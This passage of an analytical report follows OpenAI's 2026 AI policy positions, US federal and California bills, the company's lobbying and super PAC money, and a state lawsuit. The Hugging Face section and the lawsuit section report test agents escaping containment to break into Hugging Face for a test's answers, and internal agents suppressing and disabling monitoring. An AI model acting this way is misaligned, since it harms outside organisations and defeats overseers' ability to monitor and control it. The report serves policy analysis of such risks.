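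OpenAI also proposed periodic assessments by CAISI-certified experts, because officials learn little from a test just before release about what happens inside a laboratory in the preceding months. The experts would examine progress towards self-improvement, the company's internal use of powerful models, its security, and its monitoring of its own systems. Federal agencies would also stop using frontier models that had not undergone a recognised evaluation, which would give at least the developers that sell to the government a commercial reason to cooperate.

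### Reverse federalism and its critics

OpenAI proposes a route to a national law that it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws on frontier safety and Congress then adopts their common content nationwide. The federal law would displace state laws on the same risks, but states could still legislate on other subjects, such as children's safety, electricity and AI education.

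Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes this as a backup plan, which Lehane adopted because the industry's push for a friendly federal law was foundering. He was lobbying legislatures to pass safety laws that the industry could accept, in a "critical mass" of states. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, a frequent critic of the company, was pleasantly surprised that it had endorsed Illinois's mandatory audits. He was less impressed by the slogan, which he later said "seems kinda like normal federalism". Congress has indeed often copied policies that states tried first, but OpenAI's plan is less usual in that the states would then lose the power to go further.

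On 15 July Lehane named three elements he considered essential for state rules in the meantime: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He argued that anything beyond them risked "policy creep" and a patchwork that would divert developers' resources from safety. He also thought states should leave highly technical reviews and major national security risks to federal experts.

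The blueprint offered a fairer exchange than OpenAI's 2025 proposal, because federal duties would replace the state ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought it could be the minimum workable deal if the details were good. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that reviewed each provision, found that most of the details did not exist yet. There are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or self-improvement. OpenAI left "severe risk" undefined, although the evaluations, whistleblower protections and liability rules all depend on the term. The think tank cited a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks as a warning because, four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

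Its larger objection was that Congress can displace state law on the day it passes a statute, but CAISI would need years to hire evaluators and certify assessors, and in the meantime companies might face neither working state rules nor working federal ones. OpenAI had asked for preemption only once the federal framework was "in place", which partly answers the objection. Little would lapse if the statute copied the states' publishing and reporting duties from the first day, since no state requires developers to submit to official tests. The risk is a statute that displaces state law immediately but leaves those duties to later regulations.

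The think tank also questioned the plan to build a market of private assessors from scratch. It argued that a government team might be quicker and more independent, since there were only about five frontier laboratories to examine.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, two days after the blueprint, Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft is 269 pages long and has four more sponsors, two from each party. The bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, a third of what the imagined company spends on training one model.

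The draft and the blueprint both build on the state laws, but they are strict on different points. The comparison below takes its account of the draft mainly from *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group that specialises in data policy.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of the largest developers | Every year, on whether they comply | Within a year of enactment and then every six months, on whether they comply and whether their safeguards are adequate |
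| Federal testing before release | Compulsory for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready | Voluntary |
| Approval before release | None | None |
| Incident reports | For deployed models, with no deadline proposed | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | Up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |
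| State laws displaced | Those on the same frontier risks, with no end date | Those that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years |

OpenAI went further than the legislators' draft on testing, but less far on audits. The draft's auditors would have to judge whether a company was managing catastrophic risk well enough, so a company could not pass an audit just by keeping modest promises. The head of CAISI could order extra audits, for instance after a serious incident. The draft would require federal licences for auditors, but not for AI companies or their models.

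A developer that left its safety framework unpublished for 30 days could owe $30 million. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the daily limit could also make penalties lower than under the state laws, which do not clearly stop a court from fining a company for several violations on one day.

The three-year freeze was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium that the Senate had rejected in 2025. It would have left alone general laws and rules on how companies sell or use AI. But it would have most affected the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which OpenAI was presenting as examples to follow. The boundary between developing and using AI would also have been hard to draw. A state could probably still have regulated how companies offer chatbots to children, but perhaps not by requiring them to train the underlying model differently.

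In his July post, Lehane called the work of Obernolte and Trahan "a productive step forward" and said that no draft with a realistic chance of passing would be perfect. The sponsors then moved the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier had already changed the debate.

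### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents used stolen login details and a previously unknown flaw, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that they had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California later alleged that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

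The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that no rule required OpenAI to reveal any of this. California's definition of a critical safety incident generally depends on actual harm, such as death or injury, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI's blueprint would not have required a report either, because its reporting duty applied to incidents "involving deployed models" and these models were still being tested. The Great American AI Act might have covered the break-in, since its definition did not require actual harm.

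Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that tests should look for events of this kind, giving the example of a model escaping from its developer's computers. The break-in also exposed a weakness in rules that apply only from release, since a licence to deploy would not have affected models that OpenAI had not yet tried to deploy. A licence to develop, which his written testimony had also covered, could have set conditions on how the company tested them.

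Altman met members of Congress in Washington the following week, on 29 July. He told reporters that he was "certainly" in favour of legislation on AI and cybersecurity, though he had not discussed particular bills, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). He thought it important for the government to be able to test frontier models with new levels of ability. But he would not commit to mandatory vetting, although OpenAI had called for mandatory evaluation eight weeks earlier. He may have understood "vetting" to mean approval, which the blueprint had ruled out. OpenAI's written position was now firmer than what Altman said in person, the reverse of 2023.

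### The August request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, which it had declined to support until Newsom signed it. Its global affairs team proposed on LinkedIn that developers be required to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The Next Web describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to ask for changes to the law. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks 18 days earlier.

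Calvin found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the proposal. He wrote that the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers, so it helped to hear it from OpenAI. The proposal was a substantive change for the company. Five weeks earlier, Lehane had warned states against adding to the three essential elements, and the proposal added monitoring during training.

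The request revived the old suspicion about competition. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in systems for controlling AI, said the extra staff and technology could create a "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself had reported that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura's criticism is more credible because his firm might well sell more under such a law. But he assumed that the requirements would eventually reach smaller companies, which SB 53 largely exempts.

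The argument is harder to dismiss when applied to large rivals. OpenAI was already paying for tighter controls after July, so a legal duty would have cost it little more, while competitors with looser controls would have had to catch up. The same fact supports a more generous reading, that a company falls behind if it slows down alone and may reasonably want a law that binds everyone. A Google DeepMind employee made this point to Business Insider, asking whether anyone thought that Elon Musk's company xAI "would ever slow down voluntarily". Kimura accepted that the rules might both help OpenAI and be necessary.

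The proposal was unlikely to succeed because the legislature's session had only days left. In September, Lehane was still saying that OpenAI had advocated part of it, a duty to notify victims.

### The September call for mandatory national rules

On 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning. His reasons were the abilities of Astra, a new OpenAI model that the company had slowed because of its skill at hacking, and early evidence that AI was accelerating research. He asked for common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules on reporting incidents, and shared ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. He referred readers to the June blueprint for the design of the regulation.

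Lehane went beyond the blueprint on monitoring. He wanted the law to require developers to monitor for misalignment, in which a model pursues an objective in ways that violate human intent, and to demonstrate that their safeguards work. If a model under development or evaluation broke into another organisation's systems, its developer would have to notify the victim promptly in writing. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in but not an escape that stayed within the developer's own network. Lehane said that OpenAI was still working out which other incidents the law should include.

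Some press coverage credited Lehane with a further demand. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, listed "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment among the rules that OpenAI wanted Congress to impose. In Lehane's post, the gate is a check that OpenAI had introduced and ran itself, which required Astra to go through an evaluation before wider use inside the company. The evaluation OpenAI wanted from the government was still the one in the blueprint.

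Lehane wanted the rules to apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. He also opposed using frontier rules to restrict models with published weights, most of which he thought competed on cost and control rather than at the frontier. The 2026 plan did not include the part of the 2023 licence that had most threatened open developers, the power to order a developer to withdraw a model.

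Against the five elements of the 2023 proposal, OpenAI's position in September comes out as follows.

| 2023 proposal | OpenAI in September 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A new federal agency licenses models above a threshold | CAISI evaluates the most capable models but licenses none; the threshold depends on capability, as Altman had preferred | Dropped, except for the type of threshold |
| The agency can revoke a licence | No licence exists to revoke; governments would help set standards for slowing or stopping development | Dropped |
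| A model must pass tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment | A compulsory evaluation with published findings, but no pass mark | Half kept |
| Independent experts audit models against safety standards | Yearly audits of compliance, and periodic assessments by certified experts | Kept and extended |
| Smaller developers face lighter rules | The rules cover only a few leading laboratories | Kept |

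### Whether the evaluation amounts to a licence

A compulsory evaluation is much weaker than a licence. Under OpenAI's plan, a company that has heard nothing by the deadline may release its model, whereas a licence would require it to wait for approval. Even if the evaluators find a serious danger, the developer still decides whether to release the model. CAISI could not revoke approval later, because the plan does not require its approval for a release.

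The evaluation could still influence a company's decision. Customers, journalists and investors would read the published findings, and federal agencies could not use a model that had skipped a recognised evaluation. A developer that ignored CAISI's advice might also struggle to persuade a court that it had taken proper care, though a court would act only after an accident. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that the requirement binds companies only as far as CAISI has the capacity to keep up with them.

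OpenAI gave two reasons for not proposing a veto: it wanted several sources of expertise rather than a "single institutional gatekeeper", and it thought CAISI should take on powers gradually. The second reason is a good one, given how small and new CAISI is. Ten days after the blueprint, the Commerce Department shut off two Anthropic models by letter, which showed how clumsily the government could act without a proper procedure. But OpenAI could have proposed phasing in a veto, as it did with the evaluation. Eight days after the blueprint, Anthropic published a framework that would let the government block or reverse a deployment.

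OpenAI moved closer to Altman's second element after July but did not reach it. The Next Web reported that Lehane told the Guardian in August that a national law should include a pause mechanism. In September he wrote that governments should establish shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He did not say who could order a pause or what would happen to a company that refused. His firmest commitment was that OpenAI would stop its own work if it could not make a system safe. If Congress gave a public authority the power to order a pause, it would restore much of what Altman proposed when he agreed with Graham that an agency should be able to take away a licence.

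### What changed after the incident

Several positions that newspapers treated as new in September dated from June, when OpenAI asked for mandatory evaluation, yearly audits, protection of model weights and whistleblowers, and rules aimed at the largest laboratories. It had also decided against a government veto by then, and it kept to that decision after its own agents attacked another company.

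The incident changed OpenAI's position more clearly in three ways. OpenAI began asking for legal duties during training and testing, whereas it had earlier limited incident reports to deployed models. It began to discuss stopping as well as testing. It also became more relaxed about state laws. In July Lehane had feared "policy creep", but in September he wrote that states should "raise the bar" until Congress acted, and that harmonising their laws did not mean freezing them. The September post does not mention preemption, though it relies on a blueprint that calls for it.

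Lehane also explained his change of mind, which Altman had not done before the Senate in 2025. He announced OpenAI's support for four more California bills, saying that the company had previously declined to endorse some of them but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. Only one of the four, SB 1119, would put substantial new duties on a company like OpenAI. It covers children's use of companion chatbots and resembled measures that OpenAI (2026) told Newsom it had long supported. SB 813 would set up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. AB 1864 would require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders, which targets suppliers rather than chatbots, as some early critics of licensing had recommended.

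Endorsing SB 813 still changed OpenAI's position somewhat, because Lehane had argued in July against states conducting technical reviews. He now wrote that OpenAI preferred a federal assessment system but that California could help establish the rules in the meantime.

On 14 September Altman added that OpenAI would not wait for Congress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked Washington for an antitrust exemption so that companies could agree to slow down together. Altman welcomed a federal framework but wrote that OpenAI did not need "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). He said that OpenAI now wrote a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run it expected to increase capability significantly. He thought earlier company policies had focused too much on the release of finished models.

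This partly matched what Altman told Hawley in 2023, that models should have to meet safety standards before training. But a regulator could reject a company's safety case and forbid the training run, while OpenAI writes its own safety case and decides whether it is good enough. Voluntary action like this is useful while no law exists, and it would be unfair to criticise the company for starting early. But it can also reduce the pressure for a law, as the White House commitments probably did in 2023.

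Others doubted the company's motives. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider thought OpenAI was able to advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI and now leads an institute that works on verifying AI companies' claims, wrote in the Guardian, "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails". He recalled that some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. His complaint fits OpenAI's record, though by then the company had changed its terms for preemption.

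### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in, about two months after his office announced an investigation. He alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

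Bonta sued under two general laws, one on unfair business practices and one on public nuisances, which are activities that interfere with a community's shared rights. As the two news reports describe them, the claims do not rely on frontier safety law, which is consistent with the finding that the break-in fell outside SB 53. He wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its commercial company. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. The surrender of profits and the court orders matter more than the penalties. An order to stop certain kinds of testing would be the closest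 thing to a revoked licence that any American authority has sought against OpenAI.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office, and that it wanted strong safety standards for the whole industry, Boone reports.

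The duty to notify outside victims that OpenAI asked for in September would probably not have brought to light all the incidents missing from the count of 27 out of 80, because many of them may never have involved another organisation. Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If that can happen, a law that only requires developers to monitor their models may achieve little unless outsiders check whether the monitoring works. The independent assessments in the June blueprint would have included such checks, but Congress had not enacted them.

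### Where the bills stood in December 2026

California quickly enacted most of the bills that OpenAI endorsed in September. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, the day of Lehane's post, according to CIO Dive, though Stanciuc puts the signing a day earlier. OpenAI's support therefore came after the legislature had passed the bills and can hardly have affected the outcome.

| Bill | What it does | Status |
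|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets rules for independent organisations that assess AI safety | Signed in September, in effect from 1 January 2027 |
| AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and standards for them | Signed in September |
| AB 1864 | Makes gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards | Became law on 30 September |
| SB 1119 | Requires age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Passed by the legislature and sent to Newsom by early September |

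*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the country but describes its framework as voluntary. SB 813 and AB 1405 together give California rules for the people who check AI systems. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire these checkers, and legislators had removed the audit requirement from SB 53 the year before. The date for AB 1864 comes from CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026).

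Congress had passed none of the federal rules that OpenAI wanted by the end of its committees' summer work. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The closest to OpenAI's blueprint was the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena counted a bill with the same combination of duties among those through committee by mid-September, but it had not reached the House floor. A Senate draft would let the government stop a release. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but he did not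 name a bill.

In early December, the current Congress had only weeks left. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lehane had allowed for this in August, when he estimated that a national law might come in the first part of 2027.

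## Lobbying, campaign money and legal pressure

OpenAI's letters and testimony show what the company was willing to ask for in public. Payments leave a separate record, because US companies must report their federal lobbying, and super PACs must name their donors. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but not in coordination with candidates. A payment is good evidence that someone considered an outcome worth the money, but poor evidence of why. Most of the payments date from 2025 and 2026, so they are better evidence of what OpenAI and its officers wanted then than of what Altman believed in May 2023.

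### Federal lobbying since 2023

OpenAI did hardly any lobbying in Washington when Altman asked the Senate to introduce AI licensing. Its reported lobbying spending then grew more than elevenfold in two years.

| Period | OpenAI's federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2023 | About $260,000 |
| 2024 | About $1.8 million |
| 2025 | About $3.0 million |
| January to March 2026 | $1.0 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.2 million |

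The 2024 total comes from the *OpenAI* page on PowerMap, a website that compiles disclosure data. OpenAI spent $2.1 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to PowerMap (2026), and $890,000 in the last three, according to its own filing, *Lobbying Report* (2026). The 2026 figures are from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Quartz (2026).

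OpenAI spent only $260,000 on lobbying in 2023, which is some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. A company hoping to lock out competitors would have pressed for a statute quickly, and that sum does not look like a determined attempt to pass one. But Altman could get a meeting with almost any senator that year, so he may not have needed many lobbyists.

These disclosures show little about what OpenAI asked for. The law requires companies to list bill numbers as far as practicable, but the filing for the last quarter of 2025 lists none. It gives only subjects, such as "Artificial intelligence, copyright", and reports that four in-house lobbyists approached both houses of Congress, the White House and the Commerce and Labor departments. President Trump issued his order against state AI laws that quarter, but the filing doesn't show whether OpenAI lobbied for the order, against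 it or not at all.

Federal reports also leave out lobbying in state capitals, where legislators wrote SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and in Brussels, where OpenAI had lobbied on the EU's AI Act. The table therefore omits OpenAI's lobbying on most of the bills that were likely to pass.

Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and $1.97 million in the second, more than OpenAI in both quarters. Its lobbyists covered export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Both companies still spend much less on lobbying than the largest technology firms. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog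 group Project On Government Oversight, found a spike in the major AI companies' lobbying in that quarter.

### Leading the Future

Much larger sums went into elections. In August 2025, the month after the Senate struck out the moratorium, a group of technology investors and executives launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that it had $100 million to support AI-friendly candidates in both parties. The super PAC runs an affiliate for each party and funds Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors.

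The model was Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome regulation, and giving money to allies and possible allies on both sides. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had set up Fairshake, according to Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*.

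NOTUS (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, eventually gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, eventually gave $25 million together. Other donors included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity.

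The group wanted a single national framework for AI that would override state laws. In 2025 it and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. The group's co-strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that it backed candidates who "understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". OpenAI had asked the White House for something close to this in March 2025, and both OpenAI and the group gave few details of what the national framework would contain.

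TBPN Digest's *A16z and OpenAI's Greg Brockman back $100M 'Leading the Future'* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, adds that the group would support opponents of an "AI FDA" that would approve models before release. If this second-hand account is accurate, OpenAI's president was funding opposition to something close to what its chief executive had requested two years earlier.

### Brockman's gift and the company's position

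The Brockmans' $25 million was more than three times what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying from 2023 to mid-2026. They gave another $25 million to a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Gold's February 2026 CNN report, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*.

In a February memo, Lehane told staff that OpenAI was not contributing to political action committees or politically active nonprofits. He told CNN that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending. On 1 June, OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. It said that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations".

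The separation is real in one sense, since an executive may spend his own money as he likes and other OpenAI employees gave to the opposing side. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* found that the June post had left out Lehane's part in creating the group. He was one of several people who advised on setting up the super PAC and its affiliates. People in AI policy circles also believe he picked Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the group denied this when asked. OpenAI said the group had consulted Lehane when it was starting and that he had no current involvement.

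Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Leamer may have been speaking loosely. The Brockmans' money could have reached his organisation through Leading the Future, which funds it, and he may have thought of that money as OpenAI's. Axios also treated the Brockmans' money as OpenAI's in March, when it called the winners of three Republican primaries "pro-OpenAI lawmakers" in *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

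*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, also counts OpenAI among the donors behind a total of more than $180 million. This seems to conflict with the company's denials, and the total is better treated as an industry figure than as evidence that OpenAI donated.

In 2025 OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future both wanted preemption. They began to diverge in the spring of 2026 because OpenAI was moving towards state safety laws. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, but after its employees objected, it dropped that bill and endorsed SB 315. Build American AI also endorsed SB 315 after the legislature had passed it, and Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act. Another group backed by a16z had opposed both laws. Transformer noted that the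 super PAC's changes matched OpenAI's, which could mean that OpenAI still had influence, though the group may have decided that opposing every state law was unpopular.

OpenAI employees pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May. About ten days after the June post, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here", and that he and his wife had no plans to give more, although Leading the Future had earlier announced a second $25 million from them. In July, a group of employees pledged more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. Brockman's message became public only at the end of September (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, citing the New York Times).

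Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the staff with the reversal. Brockman's words support this, but they do not suggest that he had changed his mind about regulation. He had said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions, but he did not renounce its aims.

Brockman's gifts are also weak evidence about the 2023 proposal because Altman made that proposal, and two founders of a company can disagree. The $25 million gift does show that one of OpenAI's most senior officers thought preemption was worth that much in 2025, and that the company accepted the association until its own staff complained.

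### Anthropic's money and the campaign against Alex Bores

A few months later, Leading the Future gained an opponent of similar size, a network called Public First that wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced $20 million for Public First Action, a related nonprofit that, in Anthropic's words, "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU (2026)). Anthropic stipulated that the money could not go towards elections, Sledge reports. The restriction may matter less than it appears, because the nonprofit can use the $20 million for public education and spend its other income on elections. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money.

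David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", the same accusation critics had made against Altman in 2023. Anthropic's donations show that it thought regulation worth paying for, but they don't establish whether it wanted safety or an advantage, just as Brockman's donations don't establish his motive.

The two networks opposed each other in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two sides, about two-fifths of their spending on primaries that year.

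The choice of target is odd if one looks only at the law, because Governor Hochul had already softened the RAISE Act and Leading the Future itself eventually endorsed it. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending, offered a better explanation in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). She thought that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates who might take a position on it.

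Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The attack may have punished the author of a safety law, but it did not elect an opponent of regulation. Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies got very little in return for their spending across 35 elections. In those races, groups favouring safety rules spent nearly $28 million and Leading the Future's side spent $22 million.

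Elsewhere, Leading the Future mostly chose candidates who were likely to win. It spent at least $500,000 on each of the three Republicans who won primaries in Texas and North Carolina in March. In May it endorsed three Democrats, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Richie Torres, all of whom had said AI needs regulation (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026)). It was evidently willing to support candidates who favored some rules, as long as they might accept a national one.

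### The November 2026 results

After the New York primary, the networks largely avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Money hardly changes the result in such seats, so the spending was more likely meant to build goodwill with people who would soon be in Congress.

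Its largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million, which two of its super PACs spent on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

The verdict gave Public First too much credit. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, which suggests that party mattered more than views on AI law. Voters were also angry about data centres, and sided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures the same day. Some may have rejected Graham over electricity bills or land use rather than because they wanted safety audits.

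AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His comment was about results and did not address whether Leading the Future's aims had been right.

### The subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI also used the courts to put pressure on some of its critics. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California legislature, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with an OpenAI subpoena at his home. Calvin's group, Encode, had sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53. He said publicly in October that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and that its requests covered SB 53. He accused the company of using its legal fight with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate its opponents.

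OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that the subpoena was part of the lawsuit Musk had brought over OpenAI's conversion from a non-profit. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know why and who was funding Encode. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards. Calvin denied that Musk was involved in Encode's work. Encode refused to hand over the messages, and Calvin said OpenAI did not pursue the matter.

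OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits. Most had objected to its corporate restructuring and only some had worked on state bills, so the dispute was wider than SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had spoken to about the restructuring. He said he would willingly have told the company that he had no money from Musk. Insurers afterwards declined to cover his organisation.

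Kwon's explanation accounts for part of this. OpenAI may reasonably ask whether Musk is paying the groups that support his lawsuit against it, and lawyers often begin with broad demands. That does not explain the request about SB 53. A group's correspondence on a state safety bill has little to do with whether Musk financed a court brief, but it would be useful to a company lobbying on that bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

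None of this proves that OpenAI set out to silence anyone, since the demands are also consistent with careless and aggressive litigation. The effect on an organisation with a handful of staff may be similar, because it has to hire lawyers either way. OpenAI's later statements on political conduct are in some tension with the episode. In June 2026 it wrote that advocacy groups should not use "astroturfing", which means disguising paid campaigning as spontaneous public opinion. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X, which The Midas Project had helped to expose.

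### The state policy team

By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was putting more effort into state legislatures and hiring people to match. In September it announced three appointments to its global affairs team, as Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reported:

- Jessica Schumer, who had led Amazon's public policy work in New York, would cover the Northeast. Her father, Chuck Schumer, leads the Senate's Democrats.
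- Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for Meta and for the speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives, would cover the Southeast.
- Thomas MacLellan, who had worked for several cybersecurity companies and for the National Governors Association, would handle the states' cyber defence policy.

The appointments fit Lehane's "reverse federalism" and his promise, four days later, to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acts. Hiring staff shows firmer commitment than a slogan does, but the same team could push for stronger laws in one state and weaker ones in another, and federal disclosures would not cover either effort.

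Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasted Lehane's work in the states with the super PAC that OpenAI's president had helped fund to override the states. She argued that the constant was "who holds the pen". This fairly describes the letter to Newsom, in which OpenAI proposed to satisfy California's law through agreements it had negotiated elsewhere. It fits the Illinois audits and the August request to strengthen SB 53 less well, because both would add to the company's duties.

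Curi credits OpenAI with influencing the transparency laws of California and New York. OpenAI plausibly influenced the clause on federal standards in SB 53, but its influence on the bill's other late concessions is harder to establish because trade associations were also lobbying against the bill.

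## How other AI executives' positions moved

OpenAI stopped asking for licences when the White House had turned against regulation and competition with China dominated the debate. Other AI companies faced the same conditions, so whether they changed their positions in the same way helps show how much of OpenAI's change came from the political climate and how much was its executives' choice. Microsoft and Anthropic are the most useful comparisons, because both wanted strict federal rules for the most capable models in 2023.

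### Microsoft and the licence for data centres

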